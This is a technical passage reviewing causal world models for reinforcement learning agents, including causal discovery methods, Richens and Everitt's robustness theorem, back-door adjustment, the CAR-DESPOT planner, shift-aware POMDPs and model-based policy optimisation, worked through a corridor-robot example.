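Yu and colleagues were building on earlier work. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, also use one test per pair of variables, under much the same assumptions. They measure dependence by conditional mutual information, which for an edge from variable i to variable j is the average over the data of

log [ p(next j | action, full state) / p(next j | action, state without i) ].

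This is zero if variable i adds nothing to the prediction. The graph gets an edge when the average reaches a threshold ε, so raising ε makes the graph sparser, whereas raising η makes it denser.

Taken literally, this requires a separate predictor for every pair of variables, or d² networks for d variables. Wang and colleagues use only d. Each network turns each input into a list of numbers, then takes the largest number in each position across the lists. Setting every number in an input's list to minus infinity removes that input, so the same network can predict with or without it. During training, they leave out a randomly chosen input each time.

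A planner can also use the finished graph to identify variables it can ignore. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. The doors are controllable, because the robot's actions affect them. An obstacle that the robot can't move may still block a door, so the planner has to keep track of it. The clock neither responds to the robot nor affects anything that does, so the planner can drop it. This works for any task whose reward doesn't depend on the dropped variables, so it wouldn't work if the robot were rewarded for opening a door at 1 p.m.

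In a simulated chemistry task with ten objects that change colour, the method classified 99.1% to 100% of the possible edges correctly, depending on the shape of the true graph. For a simulated robot arm, it classified 90.2% correctly, compared with 84.4% for another method that penalises the number of inputs. The arm's graph has 552 possible edges, so the method misclassified about 54.

Wang and colleagues then moved some objects to positions that never occurred in training and tested how well the models predicted the other variables. Models that use every input had done as well as the causal model on familiar states, but in some of the more complex environments their accuracy fell by 60% to 90%, while the causal model's accuracy barely changed.

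More recent evidence suggests that the benefit depends on the data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a graph on matched data. The graph made no direct difference when the models could observe everything, even in unfamiliar situations, but it helped when part of the state was hidden or when the layout of the environment changed. One possible explanation is that an ordinary network already learns which inputs to ignore when the data are rich enough.

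### Behaviour the agent never tried

Two of the graphs that Yu and colleagues discovered have obvious gaps. In the StarCraft task, there is no edge from the number of workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that provide income. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the variable for coming to rest has no causes, even though the graph came from 150,000 recorded steps. Yu and colleagues attribute both gaps to the agents' behaviour. The StarCraft agent did not explore enough of what happens with more workers, and the landing policy gave too few opportunities to learn what brings the craft to rest.

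This would happen in the corridor if the operators had driven fast on every dry trip and slowly on every wet one. Fast trips would arrive on time 90% of the time and slow trips 70%. But the floor and the speed would each reveal the other, so once we knew one, the other would add nothing to the prediction. The rule would therefore give arrival no parents, although both variables affect it. Faithfulness fails here, so the guarantee that any policy's data give the same graph no longer applies.

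Weaker habits can also make us miss an edge. In the original corridor, where operators drove fast on 10% of wet trips, the conditional mutual information between speed and arrival is 0.026. If they had driven fast on only 1% of wet trips, it would be 0.007. With a threshold of 0.01, we would keep the edge in the first case and drop it in the second, even though speed has the same effect in both.

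A missing edge can therefore mean either no effect or no evidence. Yu and colleagues accept the second reading for the workers. For the lander, they also conclude that coming to rest is not important to the agent's policy. That doesn't follow, because a policy could depend heavily on coming to rest and still produce data too uniform to reveal its causes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that narrow exploration can also have the opposite effect and strengthen misleading correlations.

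One remedy is to have the agent look for informative transitions. Wang and colleagues reward it for reaching transitions that a predictor using all the inputs predicts more accurately than one using only the discovered parents. A large gap in accuracy suggests that the graph lacks an edge.

On the robot arm, graphs from data collected this way were 90.2% accurate. Choosing skills at random gave 89.1%, and a "curiosity" reward for any large prediction error gave 88.9%. The agent with the curiosity reward kept repeating highly random transitions, which are hard to predict even with a perfect graph. The improvement over random choice is about six edges out of 552. The method's reward also can't guide the agent towards a dependence that doesn't yet show up in the data.

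In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a library of probing skills, then favours those whose results differ most between two values of a hidden factor. For example, lifting two cubes can reveal that one is heavier.

### The cost of testing

Each test in the method of Yu and colleagues takes time proportional to nN log N, where n is the number of variables and N is the number of transitions. There are about n² pairs to test, so the total time grows as n³N log N, and doubling the number of variables multiplies it by about eight. The original StarCraft interface provides hundreds of variables, which Yu and colleagues consider intractable for causal discovery, so they reduced them to six.

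Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, replace the independence tests with estimates of effect size. For each ordered pair of variables, they fit a model that predicts the change in the second variable from the first variable and all the others. The model is a sum of many small regression trees and also provides a measure of uncertainty. Across many recorded situations, they compare the model's prediction when the first variable is set to a "treated" value with its prediction when that variable is set to a "control" value. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, they draw an edge.

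On the largest test, with 14 variables, the method took 0.5 seconds, while the standard discovery algorithms PC and FCI took 20.9 and 7.4 seconds. But those are general-purpose algorithms that may have to try many different sets of variables to condition on. In the worst case, the computation they need grows as n to the power k + 2, where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. Zhang and colleagues say this also limits Yu and colleagues' approach. However, the two-layer graph needs only one test per pair of variables, and Zhang and colleagues report no timings against that rule. The n² figure they give for their own method counts the models to fit, and each model takes longer to fit as the data grow.

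Requiring a consistent sign can also miss real effects. In the corridor, switching from slow to fast raises the chance of arriving on time by 0.1 on a dry floor and lowers it by 0.6 on a wet one. If 70% of the floors are dry, the effect is positive in 70% of cases and negative in 30%. Neither share reaches 97.5%, so the rule would miss the edge from speed to arrival. Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative that groups similar situations and draws an edge if any group shows a consistent effect.

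Zhang and colleagues also differ from Yu and colleagues in describing their graphs as stand-ins for the trained policy's behaviour. In their graph for the strategy game MicroRTS, the variables are counts of units, with no separate variable for the agent's actions. An edge from barracks to light units therefore reflects both the rules of the game and the policy's habit of using barracks to produce light units. If the policy changed, the edge could disappear even though the rules stayed the same.

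Zhang and colleagues check how much their graph depends on the cut-off. In one MicroRTS example, moving from a 90% to a 95% interval removed five edges, and moving to 99% removed three more. They don't measure the accuracy of the edges against a known graph.

Even when the causal graph is learned from data, people still have to choose its variables. Zhang and colleagues propose having several experts watch the same replays and suggest variables independently. The experts then discuss their disagreements while viewing the relevant replay and vote on each candidate variable, with votes weighted by confidence. Finally, the researchers check the code that computes each variable against the experts' labels on new replays.

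### Recovering a model from a capable agent

Many successful agents have no explicit causal graph. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must still have learned one in some form.

The task is modeled as an influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The changes considered are local interventions, which transform a variable's value without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing it at one value or shifting it by a constant. Mixtures are also allowed, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

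By the theorem, an agent's optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions. If the agent's regret is instead at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may miss some weak edges and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies for the changed environments.

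The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- The investigator knows the utility function.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.

The agent may also know which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since adapting to unknown changes is at least as hard.

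The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take a corridor robot with no floor sensor, and let its utility be the chance of arriving on time. An investigator knows the table of arrival chances but not the probability w that the floor is wet. She tells the robot that a cleaner will leave the floor alone with probability q and dry it otherwise, so the chance of a wet floor becomes qw. When q is 0, an optimal robot drives fast, and when q is 1, it drives slowly. It switches where the two speeds are equally good:

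0.9 − 0.8qw = 0.8 − 0.1qw, which gives qw = 1/7.

If the robot switches at q = 0.476, the investigator can conclude from its choice of speed alone that the floor is wet 30% of the time (w = 0.3).

The same method can identify what makes the floor wet. Suppose it rains on one trip in six, and the floor is wet on 80% of rainy trips and 20% of the others, so it is still wet on 30% of trips overall. The investigator repeats the procedure with rain fixed to "yes" and then to "no", and the robot now switches at q = 0.18 and q = 0.71 respectively. Because these values differ, the investigator can conclude that rain affects the floor, and can calculate the 80% and the 20% from them. Richens and Everitt continue in this way, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes.

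The estimate is less precise when the robot is imperfect. A robot that tolerates a loss of up to one percentage point in its chance of arriving on time may switch anywhere between q = 0.43 and q = 0.52. The investigator's estimate of w could then be anything from 0.27 to 0.33, so a cause that changed the wet-floor probability by only two or three points could go unnoticed.

The words "almost all" exclude tasks with finely tuned parameters. For instance, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average. The best policy would then be the same for every value of that variable, so it would be impossible to learn anything about the variable from the policy.

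The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no agent trained on them is guaranteed to adapt to all these changes. For example, paired records of symptoms and diseases may fit two models equally well, one in which the disease causes the symptoms and one in which the symptoms cause the disease. An agent needs further information or an assumption to tell which is right.

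The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where agents usually act to change their environment. A driverless car, for example, affects which lanes are free, and through them the traffic and other drivers (*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, 2025). Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion still holds in such cases. Their algorithm for extracting the causal knowledge can use anything the investigator already knows about the graph. It relies on an oracle that returns the optimal policy for any given change, but a trained agent can only approximate such an oracle.

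These theorems show that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, but they don't provide a model that a person can read. The agent's network need not have a separate part for each variable, or anything that looks like a graph. Richens and Everitt argue that we can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust agent, but they leave efficient methods for doing so to future work. Their simulations used environments with only two hidden binary variables.

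Extraction also requires the investigator to list the variables in advance and to obtain the agent's policy under many changes to them. For an agent that acts on camera images, there may be no such list. Even a perfect extraction would yield only a causal Bayesian network, so the investigator still couldn't tell whether a particular late trip would have been on time at the other speed.

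## Planning with hidden common causes and changed conditions

Counting is the obvious way to turn the operators' logs into probabilities for a planner. On average, a thousand trips would divide up like this:

| | Fast, dry | Fast, wet | Slow, dry | Slow, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 560 | 30 | 140 | 270 |
| On time | 504 | 3 | 112 | 189 |

A planner that ignores the floor chooses to drive fast, because 507 of the 590 fast trips arrived on time (85.9%), compared with 301 of the 410 slow ones (73.4%). But when the robot itself sets the speed, its chance of arriving on time is 66% if it drives fast and 77% if it drives slowly. The planner therefore picks the worse speed and overestimates its chance of arriving on time by about 20 percentage points.

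### The back-door adjustment

Write z for the floor, x for the speed and y for arrival. The corridor's SCM gives the probability of any combination as a product with one factor per equation:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

The intervention do(x) replaces the equation for speed, so the factor P(x | z) disappears. Summing what remains over the possible floors gives the back-door adjustment:

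P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) P(y | x, z)

The ordinary conditional probability looks almost the same:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

Both formulas average the same arrival chances and differ only in the weights. The adjustment weights each floor condition by how common it is overall (70% dry), while the conditional probability uses how common it was among trips at that speed (95% dry for fast trips, 34% for slow ones). With the adjustment's weights, which are the right ones, the counts in the table give an arrival chance of 0.7 × 504/560 + 0.3 × 3/30 = 0.66 for fast trips and 0.7 × 112/140 + 0.3 × 189/270 = 0.77 for slow ones.

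The name refers to back-door paths in the graph, which connect the action to the outcome and start with an arrow into the action, like speed ← floor → arrival. We can adjust for a set of variables if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the action affects. The second condition rules out variables such as wheel slip. Even if the logs recorded it, adjusting for it would hide part of the harm that speed does on a wet floor.

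The adjustment also needs data on every combination of speed and floor condition. Its success rate for fast trips on wet floors comes from 30 trips, three of which succeeded. If the operators had never driven fast on a wet floor, the data would give no value for that term in the formula.

### When nobody recorded the floor

The operators are an example of what Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, call the privileged setting, where the data come from an agent that could see parts of the state that the learner can't. In their example, which involves a button, a light and a door, records of the button and door alone don't determine how likely the door is to open if the learner presses the button. That probability can be determined if the records also include the light and there are enough of them, whatever policy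 produced them.

Without the floor, the corridor logs still limit the possible answers. They record 507 successes among the fast trips, but not how the 410 slow trips would have gone at high speed. If all 410 would have failed, the chance of arriving on time under do(fast) is 0.507, and if all would have succeeded, it is 0.917. The same reasoning for do(slow) gives a range from 0.301 to 0.891. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the logs which speed is better.

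To get a single number, we have to assume something about the hidden cause. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes that most work on reinforcement learning with unobserved confounders assumes enough about the hidden structure to recover the true effect. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) also makes such assumptions. It uses a "proximal" method, in which recorded variables stand in for the hidden one, to rewrite the expected reward in terms of observable quantities. In the corridor, a humidity reading might be one such stand-in.

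An experiment would avoid these assumptions. If the robot chose its speed by tossing a coin, the floor couldn't influence the choice, and nobody would need to record the floor. By the usual statistical standards, telling 0.66 from 0.77 would take roughly 260 trips at each speed. Cannizzaro and Kunze rule out such experiments for many of the robots they consider, because nobody can recover an underwater or planetary robot that fails while learning what to avoid.

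### CAR-DESPOT and the hidden magnet

Cannizzaro and Kunze rely instead on a site survey that records the confounder, and their planner, CAR-DESPOT, uses the resulting model. They tested it on a simulated grid three cells wide and four cells tall, where the robot starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the top-left corner. Two blocked cells in the middle column separate a left-hand route of three moves from a right-hand route of seven. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for a collision, which ends the run. On any move, it has a 5% chance of drifting to each side.

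The upper blocked cell contains an electromagnet, which disturbs the robot's sense of direction in the cell just below the goal. There, its heading is off by 90 degrees to the left or right, each with probability 0.1, and is otherwise correct. The robot can't observe this error. When its heading is off, a move "up" usually sends it sideways into a wall.

The magnet also affects which action the robot takes by reflex. When the heading is correct, the reflex is "up" only 5% of the time, but when the heading is off, it is "up" 85% of the time. Cannizzaro and Kunze chose these figures to make the confounding strong. They produce two very different predictions for "up":

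- If the robot chooses "up" deliberately, its heading is correct with probability 0.8 and it avoids drifting with probability 0.9, so it goes straight up with probability 0.72.
- If we only observe that the robot went for "up", its heading was probably off. The chance that it was correct is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.19, and the chance of going straight up is about 0.17.

Cannizzaro and Kunze drew 800,000 records from the true model, including the magnet's error, to stand in for the survey. They assumed the causal graph was known, so they fitted only its probabilities. The fitted model gave 0.72 for the deliberate move and 0.19 for the observed one.

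CAR-DESPOT is a modified version of AR-DESPOT, an existing planner that chooses one action, carries it out, updates its belief and plans again. It chooses each action by growing a tree from the current belief, with branches for every action and every observation that could follow. The full tree grows exponentially with depth, so the planner samples a limited number of scenarios, 500 in this test, and searches only the branches they reach. To simulate each move, CAR-DESPOT samples the next state from the transition function P(s′ | do(a), s), while the version used for comparison samples from P(s′ | a, s). The tree search is otherwise the same.

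Average returns over 100 runs, with later rewards discounted, were as follows:

| Model used for planning | Standard planner | CAR-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted from the survey | 0.74 ± 7.73 | 21.93 ± 9.21 |
| True model | 10.81 ± 8.53 | 15.54 ± 9.34 |

Cannizzaro and Kunze give the ± figures as standard errors. If so, the first difference is about 1.8 times its standard error and the second only 0.4 times, so chance could easily explain the second. But the figures look too large to be standard errors, because returns in this grid run from about −51 to 87, and 100 numbers in that range can't have a standard error above 7. The result with the fitted model may therefore be somewhat more reliable than the table suggests, but the result with the true model is weak either way.

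The robot's route is much clearer evidence. With the fitted model, CAR-DESPOT took the short left-hand route in all 100 runs. The standard planner strongly preferred the longer route, which makes sense if moving "up" from below the goal seems to work less than a fifth of the time. CAR-DESPOT reached the goal 53 times and the standard planner 42 times.

Even so, choosing by P(s′ | do(a), s) isn't always best. Cannizzaro and Kunze cite earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim showing that an agent can do better by taking its own reflex into account, because the reflex carries information about the hidden cause. In the grid, when the reflex is "up", the heading is off with probability 0.81. The robot should then choose "right", which most likely takes it up to the goal or harmlessly back down. When the reflex is anything else, the heading is correct with probability 0.96 and "up" is a good choice.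 Leaving drift aside, this rule, which CAR-DESPOT doesn't use, cuts the chance of a collision on that move from 20% to 7%.

Speed is a more practical obstacle. The planner had 150 seconds to choose each move, in a world of 12 cells.

### Is a POMDP's transition function already causal?

A reader who knows POMDPs may object that none of this is a fault of POMDPs. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ when the agent itself takes action a in state s. The agent's policy chooses a, and hidden causes can affect that choice only through the agent's observations. T is therefore already P(s′ | do(a), s), and filling it with figures from confounded logs is an estimation error.

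*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that the equation for a policy's value must use interventional transition probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that every standard reinforcement learning setting implicitly encodes an SCM, and they list POMDPs among the forms this can take. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* moves the hidden context into the state, which turns its confounded problem into an ordinary POMDP.

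Cannizzaro's (2025) thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, gives a later and fuller account of CAR-DESPOT but is less consistent. It calls MDPs and POMDPs "inherently associational". But it also says that most POMDP planners assume an accurate, unbiased transition model, and that value estimates from tree search become unbiased, given enough samples, if the model faithfully encodes the environment's causal mechanisms. These last two statements attribute the error to the model's numbers, not to the planner.

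The magnet experiment also supports the objection. The standard planner did worse on average even with the true model, but only because the experimenters had it condition on the robot's reflexes. Anyone who knew how often the heading was off could average over the three cases, get 0.72 for "up", and enter that in T. An unmodified AR-DESPOT would then run the same search as CAR-DESPOT. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a planner does with the wrong probabilities, and doesn't show that a causal planner beats a standard one using a correctly specified POMDP.

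Causal analysis is useful earlier, when deciding what to record and whether the records can give the right T. These decisions are hard because many confounders in robots are easy to miss. In Cannizzaro's example, a gust of wind changes both a drone's control inputs and its path. Confounding can also come from inside the robot, when one module acts on an out-of-date message from another. Sensors for every possible cause would add too much weight and use too much power and computing. The adjustment removes only the confounding that appears in the assumed graph, so a confounder that nobody thought of still biases the result.

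### Agents built on language models

The same problem affects software agents that use a large language model to operate other programs. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, consider an agent that works with separate services for orders, payments, stock and shipping. Its logs may show that payment always comes before shipment. To get a parcel sent, the agent has to determine whether payment authorises shipment, payment changes the stock record and that triggers shipment, or some hidden event triggers both payment and shipment.

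Song and Cai prove that if a back-door path stays open, a world model fitted to such logs mispredicts the effects of interventions, however much data it has. The corridor's 0.859 is a small example of this. They also show that an agent recovers the links between services better after trying more of the available actions and seeing how the other services respond.

Song and Cai's experiments show that a language model may ignore the causal information it is given, whereas a planner like CAR-DESPOT uses whatever probabilities its designers supply. Causal information helped most with structured tools, where the description of each function already lists what it requires and what it changes. In dialogue and story-like environments, agents often ignored a plain list of causal links unless a short prompt drew attention to the relevant part. They conclude that causal structure helps when the data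 can identify the links between services and the agent also receives those links in a form it can use when it acts.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) also finds that presentation matters. It compares ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show an agent at each step. Showing every tool on a causal path to the goal gave a success rate of 0.99. Showing only the next usable tool on that path gave the same success rate, but reduced the number of tools shown per step from 1.90 to 1.00 and avoided the occasional wrong or premature call. Compared with showing all 100 tools, it also cut the text processed per task from 24,569 tokens to 2,405. Both methods use the causal graph to select tools before the language model receives any input, so the model doesn't have to reason about causes.

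### Changed conditions as interventions

The magnet produces a new error at every step, and the robot can't use one error to predict the next, but many hidden conditions last longer. If a building's new cleaning schedule leaves more floors wet, it affects every trip, and each late arrival is some evidence of the change. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat such a distribution shift as an intervention on one or more of the causal POMDP's mechanisms, which is much the same approach used in the theorems about robust agents.

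They describe a shift σ to a variable X by a matrix. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that the shift turns the value xᵢ into xⱼ, and each row adds up to 1. The new probabilities are

P(X = xⱼ | parents of X; σ) = Σ pᵢⱼ P(X = xᵢ | parents of X), summing over i.

Suppose the new schedule wets half of the floors that would have been dry:

| | Becomes dry | Becomes wet |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been dry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
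| Would have been wet | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a wet floor rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The arrival chances for each combination of speed and floor stay the same, so only the weights in the back-door formula change. Driving fast now succeeds with probability 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38, and driving slowly with probability 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.735. A planner that had stored only the figure 0.859 from the logs could not update it.

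When the shift is known, the modeller changes the affected mechanisms and solves an ordinary POMDP. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that some shift matrix can turn any distribution into any other. Their proof sets every row of the matrix equal to the target distribution, which may depend on the values of the variable's parents. The modeller may therefore need a different matrix for each combination of those values. For example, a single matrix can't make the floor depend more strongly on rain than before, because it turns a dry floor wet with the same probability whatever the weather.

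Different shifts can also have the same result. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that somebody has altered so that it lands heads three times in four. The change could turn half of the would-be tails into heads, or it could turn all of them into heads and half of the would-be heads into tails. Someone who only sees the tosses can't tell which change was made, however many tosses they see.

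### Learning which shift has happened

If the shift is unknown, the agent needs a belief about it as well as about the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan use a joint belief b(s, σ), because an observation usually bears on both at once. The update is Bayes' rule again:

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) Σ b(s, σ) Π Tᵢ(vᵢ′ | a, parents of vᵢ′; σ) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is over every previous state s, and the product is over the state variables. The same σ appears on both sides, so the shift stays fixed while the agent learns about it.

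Suppose the corridor robot starts with even odds on whether the new cleaning schedule is in force, drives fast and arrives late. A fast trip fails with probability 0.34 under the old conditions and 0.62 under the new ones. The probability of the shift therefore rises to 0.62 / (0.34 + 0.62) = 0.646. The joint belief also covers the floor on that trip:

| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
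| Floor was dry | 0.073 | 0.036 |
| Floor was wet | 0.281 | 0.609 |

A failed slow trip would have raised the probability of the shift only to 0.535, since slow trips succeed at almost the same rate under both schedules. Driving fast is a better test, but the robot has no reason to try it here, because driving slowly is the right choice under both schedules and the robot gains nothing from knowing which one applies.

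The information has value under a different shift. Suppose the building may now have a heater that dries every floor. With the heater on, fast trips succeed with probability 0.9 and slow ones with probability 0.8. If the heater is equally likely to be on or off and the robot has only one trip to make, it should drive slowly, which succeeds with probability 0.785, compared with 0.78 for driving fast.

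With two trips to make, the robot should drive fast first. If it arrives on time, the probability of the heater rises to 0.577 and it should drive fast again. If it arrives late, it should switch to driving slowly. This plan gives 1.574 expected successes, compared with 1.570 for two slow trips. The gain is tiny, but nobody had to program the robot to experiment, because choosing the plan with the highest expected reward under the joint belief leads it to do so.

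### The convexity theorem

The heater also illustrates Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem. Let p be the robot's probability that the heater is on. For a single trip, driving fast is worth 0.66 + 0.24p and driving slowly is worth 0.77 + 0.03p. Both are straight lines in p, and the best achievable value is the higher of the two. The lines cross at p = 0.52, so the best value is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces and bends upwards where they meet.

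Ordinary POMDPs with a finite number of steps have value functions of this shape. Many planning methods depend on it to store the whole function as a list of linear pieces, called α-vectors. Ceriscioli and Mohan acknowledge that uncertainty about the probabilities themselves can destroy the shape, but they prove that the value function keeps it under an unknown shift when the agent has a joint belief over states and shifts.

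The proof works backwards from the last action:

1. With one action left, the value of each action is its average reward under the joint belief, which is linear in the belief. The best value is the highest of these linear functions.
2. Now assume that the best value with n actions left is the highest of finitely many linear functions. With one more action to take, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of its updated belief, averaged over the possible observations.
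3. The updated belief contains a division by Pr(o | a, b), which isn't linear. But the average multiplies each term by the same Pr(o | a, b), so the two cancel.
4. Each remaining term is the highest of several linear functions of the current belief. Adding such terms and then taking the best action gives another function of the same kind.

The argument requires the agent to have a probability for each shift, because averaging over shifts keeps everything linear. An agent that planned for the worst shift on a list would have to take a minimum over the shifts, and the third and fourth steps would no longer hold.

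### How much tractability the theorem gives

If the agent considers finitely many shifts, Ceriscioli and Mohan's result can be proved more briefly by adding σ to the state as a hidden variable that never changes. The joint belief is then an ordinary belief over a larger state, so the classic theorem for POMDPs applies directly. Their framework adds a way to specify which mechanism has changed while leaving the others alone, which is useful whether or not the theorem is new.

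Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the preserved shape as "maintaining the tractability" of planning with α-vectors. This is fair in the sense that existing algorithms still apply, but they may not finish in a reasonable time. N linear functions at one stage can become as many as |A| × N^|O| at the next, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. For the corridor robot, with two speeds and two possible results, the limit grows from 2 functions for one trip to 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. An algorithm can discard functions that are never the highest, but this growth already makes ordinary POMDPs hard to solve.

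Unknown shifts enlarge the problem further, because considering k possible shifts multiplies the number of states by k, and k can grow quickly. If each of five mechanisms could be in any of three conditions, k would be 3⁵ = 243. Assuming that at most one mechanism changes at a time reduces this to 11 possibilities, including no change.

The theorem also allows a continuous range of shifts, such as any probability of a wet floor between 0 and 1. The value function keeps its shape, but each linear piece is now defined by a function over the whole range of shifts. A computer can't in general store such a function exactly as a finite list of numbers. The planner would have to approximate these functions, and the theorem gives no bound on the resulting error.

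Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments, so we don't know how large a problem their method can handle or how quickly an agent would identify a real shift. The closest available figure is for CAR-DESPOT, which took 150 seconds per move on 12 cells, for a robot that always knew its position and had no shift to identify.

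## Training an agent on imagined rollouts

CAR-DESPOT searches for each action while the robot waits. An agent can instead do most of the computation in advance by training on imagined rollouts until it has a good policy. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom controller this way, using a model fitted to random play. Random play reaches only some of the situations a skilled agent will face, so later methods usually alternate between collecting data in the real environment and training in the model.

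### The training loop

Yu and colleagues train agents on the same causal model that they use for explanations. Their program repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment under its current policy, and the program stores every transition in a buffer.
2. Every three to five rounds, the program reruns graph discovery on the buffer, because new behaviour may have revealed new edges.
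3. It refits the equations to the stored transitions.
4. It generates short imagined rollouts that start from real states in the buffer. At each step, the policy picks an action, the equations give a probability distribution for each next variable, and the program samples from those distributions. The user supplies the reward function.
5. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes successful actions more likely but limits how far the policy can move in one update.

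Steps 4 and 5 run 20 times before the agent acts again. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, each round has 800 real steps and about 82,000 imagined ones. In the StarCraft task, each round has 120 and about 41,000. Imagined steps require only computing time, but they contain no new information about the environment. They reproduce any errors in the model, which only real steps can correct.

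### Compounding errors

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never recovers from one, a rollout is still correct after 5 steps with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.90, and after 20 steps with probability 0.67. A real model may do worse, because after one mistake it has to predict from a state unlike any in its training data. It may do better if slightly different states tend to converge in the environment, as balls released at different points in a bowl all settle at the bottom.

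Training adds a second problem, model exploitation. It optimises the policy for predicted reward, so the policy tends to find model errors that inflate that reward. If the model wrongly predicts good grip on a patch of wet floor, the policy may learn to drive fast there.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made short rollouts a standard remedy. Its method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), starts each rollout from a real state stored in a buffer and runs it for only k steps under the current policy. These branched rollouts let the agent practise the end of a 1,000-step task without imagining everything that came before. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the buffer supplies both the model's training data and the starting states, so rollouts begin where the model has data.

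MBPO also trains several networks on different resamples of the data and picks one at random for each prediction. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network. Yu and colleagues likewise use an ensemble of five models.

Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well a policy will do in the real environment. With two of its terms combined, it is:

real return ≥ return under branched rollouts − 2r_max [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

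Here r_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The quantity ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m measures the model's error in the states that the current policy visits. Making the rollout one step longer reduces the first term in the brackets by γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) and increases the second by ε_m / (1 − γ). The extra step therefore improves the bound if γᵏ ε_π is greater than ε_m.

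In an earlier version of the bound, Janner and colleagues assumed the worst case for how the model's error grows as the policy changes. They replaced ε_m with the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. This sum is always greater than ε_π, so the best rollout length was zero. They justify using a model with an experiment in which the error of models trained on more data grew less as the policy changed. Even the improved bound is a poor guide to the exact rollout length. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, for example, it gives a best length of 69 steps.

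Short rollouts worked best in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free method soft actor-critic (SAC) did after 3 million. To check that the model was responsible, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with policy updates as frequent as MBPO's but no imagined data, and SAC learned only slightly faster than usual.

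During training, Yu and colleagues lengthen their rollouts from 1 to 5 steps in three tasks and from 5 to 10 in StarCraft. Other methods adjust the length to the situation. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews one of these, Infoprop, which separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty in the model and stops a rollout when too much information has been lost. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes models that predict a whole stretch of states at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next.

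### What a sparse graph gains and loses

A causal graph can limit how far errors spread, although they still compound. The corridor's warning light was usually on when the floor was wet. If somebody now leaves it on all day, a causal model with no arrow from the light to arrival predicts the same arrival chances as before. A dense network's prediction may change, because it uses every variable in every prediction and may have given the light some weight when the light and the floor were strongly correlated in training.

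In a model with ten variables, each with two parents, changing one variable affects on average two of the ten predictions for the next step, while in a dense network it can affect all ten. The sparse model's advantage shrinks as the rollout gets longer, because the two affected variables feed into other predictions. The change could reach about four variables after two steps and eight after three.

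The drawback is that the model can't learn an effect whose edge is missing. For example, without the edge from floor to arrival, driving fast looks better in the operators' logs, so a policy trained on imagined trips learns to drive fast. Real trips correct this slowly. If the robot adds its own fast trips to the operators' 1,000 trips, it needs about 1,000 of its own before the estimate for fast driving drops below the estimate for slow driving.

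An agent that learns only from historical records never gets this correction. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models*.

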